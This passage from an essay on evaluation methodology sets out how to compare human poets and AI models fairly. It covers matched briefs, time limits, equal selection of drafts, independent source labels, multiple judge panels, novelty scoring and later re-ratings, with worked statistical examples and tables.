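The poets and the model should get the same brief, worded the same way, such as "Write a poem of up to twenty lines about a railway station at night." They should also have the same library of earlier poems to consult. Afterwards, the researchers should search all the entries, human and machine, for copied lines.

The help each side receives is harder to match. In *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024), 199 people rated work on three tasks, and the AI generally beat people, but its success depended heavily on the prompting strategy. Someone who spends a week improving a prompt is a collaborator, so either the poets should have an editor for a week or the model should get only the brief. Teams should be matched too. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) sensibly compares pairs of AI systems with pairs of people,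 and also tests a single AI system.

The time allowed can decide whether people or machines do better. *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether AI could reproduce published AI research, and found that OpenAI's o1 was ahead of people at first but behind them after 24 hours. Today's models can work usefully for much longer, so the point at which people overtake them will have moved. Giving both sides the same number of minutes would not be fair, since a model can write a poem in seconds. A benchmark should therefore report results for several time limits, perhaps an hour, a day and a month, along with what each side's work cost.

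At present, most readers cannot find out how much time the human participants had. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires evaluators to report at least how long people had and what resources they could use. Creativity benchmarks could adopt the same rule now with almost no extra work.

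### Equal attempts and equal selection

Suppose that the quality of the model's poems and of each poet's poems follows the same bell curve. The model writes 100 poems and each poet writes 10, and the model and each poet submit only their best. On average, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 about 1.5. The model therefore appears to lead by about one standard deviation, even though its poems are no better on average. A model whose typical poem was half a standard deviation worse than the poets' would still appear to lead by about half a standard deviation.

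An early experiment shows how much selection can matter. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, had GPT-2 continue the opening lines of human poems. Readers could not reliably tell its poems from the human ones when the researchers picked the best, but they could when the researchers drew poems from the same model at random. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) adds that readers also preferred the human poems more strongly when GPT-2's were drawn at random.

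Selection can favour people too. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) compared 12 stories chosen by the *New Yorker*'s editors with 36 that language models wrote from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. *GPT Poetry* describes a study that used the first five poems ChatGPT produced in the style of each of ten poets, whatever their quality. The human poems were by writers such as Chaucer, Dickinson and Plath, whose work had gone through decades or centuries of selection. These designs can show that a model falls short of the best published writing, but not that it falls short of what writers typically produce.

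When comparing the best entry from each side, the number of entries matters, because a larger set tends to have a higher top score. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, gave human teams and teams of language models the same six problems, such as reducing plastic waste. The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but there were 4,541 AI ideas and only 341 human ones. If scores followed a bell curve, the larger number alone would raise the top score by about 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly 0.07 points, which is about a quarter of the gap. The AI teams' average was also higher, at 0.297 against 0.151, and a difference in averages doesn't grow with the number of ideas. The AI teams' lead was therefore real, but the people in the human teams had 12 minutes per problem, and just over half of them were students.

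Researchers also have to say in advance whether they will compare averages or top scores. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) lists a 2023 experiment in which chatbots' suggested uses for objects were more original than people's on average, but the best human answers beat the chatbots'.

The benchmark should allow some selection, because throwing away bad drafts is part of writing. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) distinguishes a creator's own filtering from selection across many creators. Entrants, not researchers, should do the filtering in the benchmark. An entrant's gain then depends on its judgement as well as its number of drafts. If an entrant's opinion of its own poems has a correlation of r with their quality, choosing from 100 drafts gains r × 2.5 standard deviations, and choosing from 10 gains r × 1.5. A model with an r of 0.3 would therefore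 gain 0.75 standard deviations from 100 drafts, while a poet with an r of 0.7 would gain 1.05 from 10.

Each entrant should complete the same number of poems and submit two, one it chose itself and one the researchers drew at random. The random poem shows what the entrant usually produces, while the chosen one shows what it can produce when it also has to judge its own work. If the aim is instead to compare costs, by seeing who produces the best poem for a given sum of money, the model could reasonably have as many attempts as the money buys.

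### Labels that do not depend on the maker

A second invented example shows how source labels can affect ratings. Judges rate the poems on a seven-point scale. For each poem, researchers randomly tell each judge that either a person or an AI wrote it.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poems by people | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Poems by the machine | 5.4 | 4.8 |

A study that used only true labels would find people ahead by 0.4 points, 5.2 to 4.8. With equal labels, the machine leads by 0.2, whichever label the judges see. The "AI" label lowers any poem's score by 0.6 points, which is enough to reverse the result. Only a study that tests all four combinations of author and label can show this.

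Hiding the labels is simpler, but judges may still guess who made each work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This held for AI pictures as well as human ones.

In the invented example, suppose that judges without labels guess correctly 60% of the time, as the median person did in that test, and that a guess affects their rating as much as a label would. The human poems would average 4.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 4.96, and the machine's 4.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 5.04. The machine's lead would shrink from 0.2 to 0.08. However, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether people liked pictures because they thought a human had made them, or thought so because they liked them. If the liking came first,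 the guesses would not distort the ratings.

The benchmark should therefore show each poem to three groups of judges, one that sees it labelled "human", one that sees it labelled "AI" and one that sees no label, and ask all of them at the end who they think wrote it. This deceives some judges, so the researchers have to tell them the truth afterwards. Hu and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea in a uniform style before the judges saw it. That makes sense for ideas about plastic waste but not for poems, because paraphrasing a poem turns it into a different one.

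### Panels from different communities

A benchmark should use more than one panel of judges, because even perfect agreement within one panel doesn't show that other groups would agree. For the poems, three panels might consist of magazine editors, working poets and regular readers of poetry, recruited in more than one country. Every panel should rate poems by both people and machines without seeing the other panels' ratings, and the benchmark should report each panel's result.

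In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) show why an overall average can mislead. They had 28 creative professionals from 13 countries judge AI-made advertisements, websites, videos and other designs without knowing which model had made them. The professionals tended to agree about faults such as illegible text, but once a design was competent, their choices depended more on taste. For advertising images, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.55 (where 1 is perfect agreement) as work moved from first ideas to final corrections. For web pages it fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by the end all the models' pages worked and the professionals could choose between them only by taste.

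The best model also changed with the stage of work in four of the five domains in Hopkins and colleagues' table. The exception was brand images, where Gemini 3 Image led all three stages, which contradicts their statement that no model did so in any domain. With so few judges in each domain, some of the changes in leader may be noise.

### The parts of a rating

A simple model keeps all these influences apart:

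rating = average + maker + work + label + panel + interactions + error

Here "maker" means whether a person or a machine wrote a poem, and "work" means how much better or worse that poem is than others by the same kind of maker. An interaction is an effect that depends on two things at once.

| Term | What it means | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The machine's average lead with labels and panels balanced, 0.2 in the example | The main result for a claim of equality |
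| Work | How far one poem stands out | Evidence about that poem, while the spread shows how reliable the maker is |
| Label | The effect of the word "AI", −0.6 in the example | A fact about judges, to keep out of the comparison |
| Panel | How generous a panel is | Harmless if every panel rates both sides |
| Maker × label | Whether the label affects one side's poems more | If large, report the lead under each label |
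| Maker × panel | Whether communities disagree about which side is better | If large, name the community in the claim |
| Label × panel | Whether some communities react more to labels | Helps to explain why panels differ when labels are true |
| Work × panel | Whether communities like different poems | Identifies divisive poems that an average would hide |

In the example, the maker × label term is zero, because the label lowers both sides' scores by 0.6. Suppose instead that the machine's poems scored 4.4 when labelled AI. The machine would lead by 0.2 under one label and trail by 0.2 under the other. Its average lead would be zero, but calling the two sides equal would be misleading.

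Researchers already have the statistical tools for this comparison. *Mind the Gap* (2025) collected blind ratings of 575 tasks invented by people and 176 invented by a GPT model, with about five ratings per task. It used a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source. The average ratings had reliabilities between 0.58 and 0.90, depending on the quality being rated.

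If 250 poets each write a poem and one language model writes 250, the results describe many poets but only one model, however many ratings are collected. A claim about language models in general would need many models, preferably from different companies.

### Novelty among the entrants

Judges who read one poem at a time can't notice repetition between poems, so each poem needs two novelty scores, one comparing it with the library of earlier poems and one comparing it with the other entries.

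The second score may put machines at a greater disadvantage. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues found that models' stories repeated plot elements from one attempt to the next, while human plots rarely recurred. It also describes a comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones, in which the GPT poems overused rhyme, four-line stanzas and the word "we" or related words.

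Comparing one model's hundred poems with one poem each from a hundred poets is unfair as a test of the model as a maker, because any single poet repeats favourite images too. That test should compare ten poems by the model with ten by one poet. But a chatbot that writes for a hundred customers takes the place of a hundred writers, and the comparison with a hundred poets is the right one for judging that effect. The benchmark should include both comparisons, and judges should see some of the poems in sets of ten so that they can notice repetition. Researchers should also keep duplicates in the data. Hu and colleagues removed ideas that were identical to others or irrelevant, though this can't have changed much, since they removed only about 20 out of 4,740.

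### Returning to the works later

Fresh panels should rate the same poems again after a year and after five years. Some of the original judges should return too, to show whether ratings change even when the judges stay the same. Five years is still too short to catch the slowest reversals of opinion. Jordanous notes that Bach's music was out of fashion when he died in 1750 and that wide interest revived only around 1830.

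Uptake is harder to measure fairly, because researchers can't send magazines poems with false names attached. They could instead submit work to magazines that accept AI writing and read submissions without names, then record each editor's first decision. Sales and fame would be less useful measures, because they are unpredictable even for the same song.

Later rounds can also provide evidence we can't get from ratings. In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng (2026) argues that benchmarks based on outputs cannot answer the title's question. Zeng lists ten requirements, among them that a system identify what is wrong with a situation, observe the consequences of its actions and redefine the problem in response. A benchmark could test part of this by showing poets and models how readers responded to their work, then asking for new work without saying what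 to change. Another requirement, that the machine live well alongside people, seems to be about whether a creative machine is desirable, since many creative people would not meet it.

### What existing comparisons already do

The table shows how far four existing comparisons meet these conditions.

| Comparison | Brief | Attempts and selection | Source labels | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Same instruction, with 12 minutes for people | One idea per team each time, but many more AI ideas overall | Hidden, with style made uniform | One panel of five |
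| Köbis and Mossink | Model continued the human poems' opening lines | Random and hand-picked machine poems | Hidden or true, never false | One group at a time |
| Haverals and Martin | Same story in the same styles | One version by each side | Hidden, true and reversed | People and language models |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Same prompts, but only models competed | One output per prompt | Model names hidden | Professionals in each domain |

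None of the four studies scores novelty separately against the other entries or reassesses the works years later. Hu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of averages and preregistered their main analyses. Haverals and Martin have the best labels, but they were studying style.

Popular rankings of creative writing meet fewer conditions. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes three of them. In LM Arena's creative-writing ranking, users also write the prompts. EQ-Bench uses 32 fixed prompts and has a Claude model compare the answers. The Mazur benchmark has several language models check whether a story includes required elements and reads well. All three compare models only with each other, so none can support a claim that a model matches people at creative writing.

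### Objections, and what can go

The full design looks expensive. If the poems' scores on each side have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the researchers need about 250 poems per side for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.2 points. With two labels, three panels and five judges for each combination, they need 500 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 15,000 ratings. At a minute each, the ratings would take 250 hours, not counting any extra group without labels. That is a lot for a small laboratory, but not for a company that trains language models. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 15,000 judgements. Paying 250 published poets may cost more than the ratings.

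Replacing the panels with LLM judges would save money but lose most of what the panels were meant to measure. Tutone and colleagues found that an LLM judge's ratings of human stories agreed only weakly with readers' ratings, with no reliable agreement on four of eleven qualities. Using fewer panels is a safer way to save money, though it limits the claim to one community.

Another objection is that the model will be out of date before the five-year ratings arrive. The researchers can drop the later rounds if they are only making a claim about ordinary poems today. Without those rounds, they can't tell whether the model's work lasts, so they would have to give up any comparison with eminent poets. Changing models are less of a problem because the researchers can test new ones against the same human poems, provided that they keep those poems private, so that models don't train on them, and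 have judges rate the poems again alongside the new entries.

The hardest objection is that a poet has a career and a machine has nothing equivalent. *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?* (2024) proposes comparing an AI with a hypothetical person who has had the same influences. Nobody could read a language model's training text in a lifetime, so this person can't take part in an experiment. As a practical substitute, the paper proposes testing whether the AI's responses to prompts can be told apart from those of existing human creators. This test doesn't correct for the difference in background. It can support the claim that a model's poems equal those of published poets on a given brief, but not that the model would have had an equal career.

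Any comparison of people and machines should apply equal selection to both, because otherwise the result may reflect the number of drafts. To avoid measuring prejudice, it should also label entries independently of who made them, or at least hide the labels. It can leave out the entries' novelty relative to one another when someone wants a single good poem, but not when a model will write for thousands of people.

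### What each claim requires

The four claims need different amounts of context, and the claim of equality needs the most. A benchmark that supports one of the others can be much smaller.

| Claim | Reference set | Judges and labels | Uptake | Working situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This output is creative | Earlier works in the domain | One suitable panel without labels, or a program where it can check value | Useful mainly when standards are changing | Only what is needed to rule out copying or to understand the work |
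| The system reliably produces creative outputs | Earlier works and the system's own other outputs | The same kind of panel, rating a random sample | Optional | Prompt, settings, number of attempts and failures |
| The system is a creative agent | What the system took in, including the prompt | Ratings can't settle it | How the system responds to what happens to its work | A record of who supplied the ideas, made the choices and set the standards |
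| The system equals people | Earlier works and the other entries from both sides | Several panels, with labels independent of the maker | Needed for claims about eminent creators | The same brief, sources, help and attempts, with time limits reported, for a named group of people |
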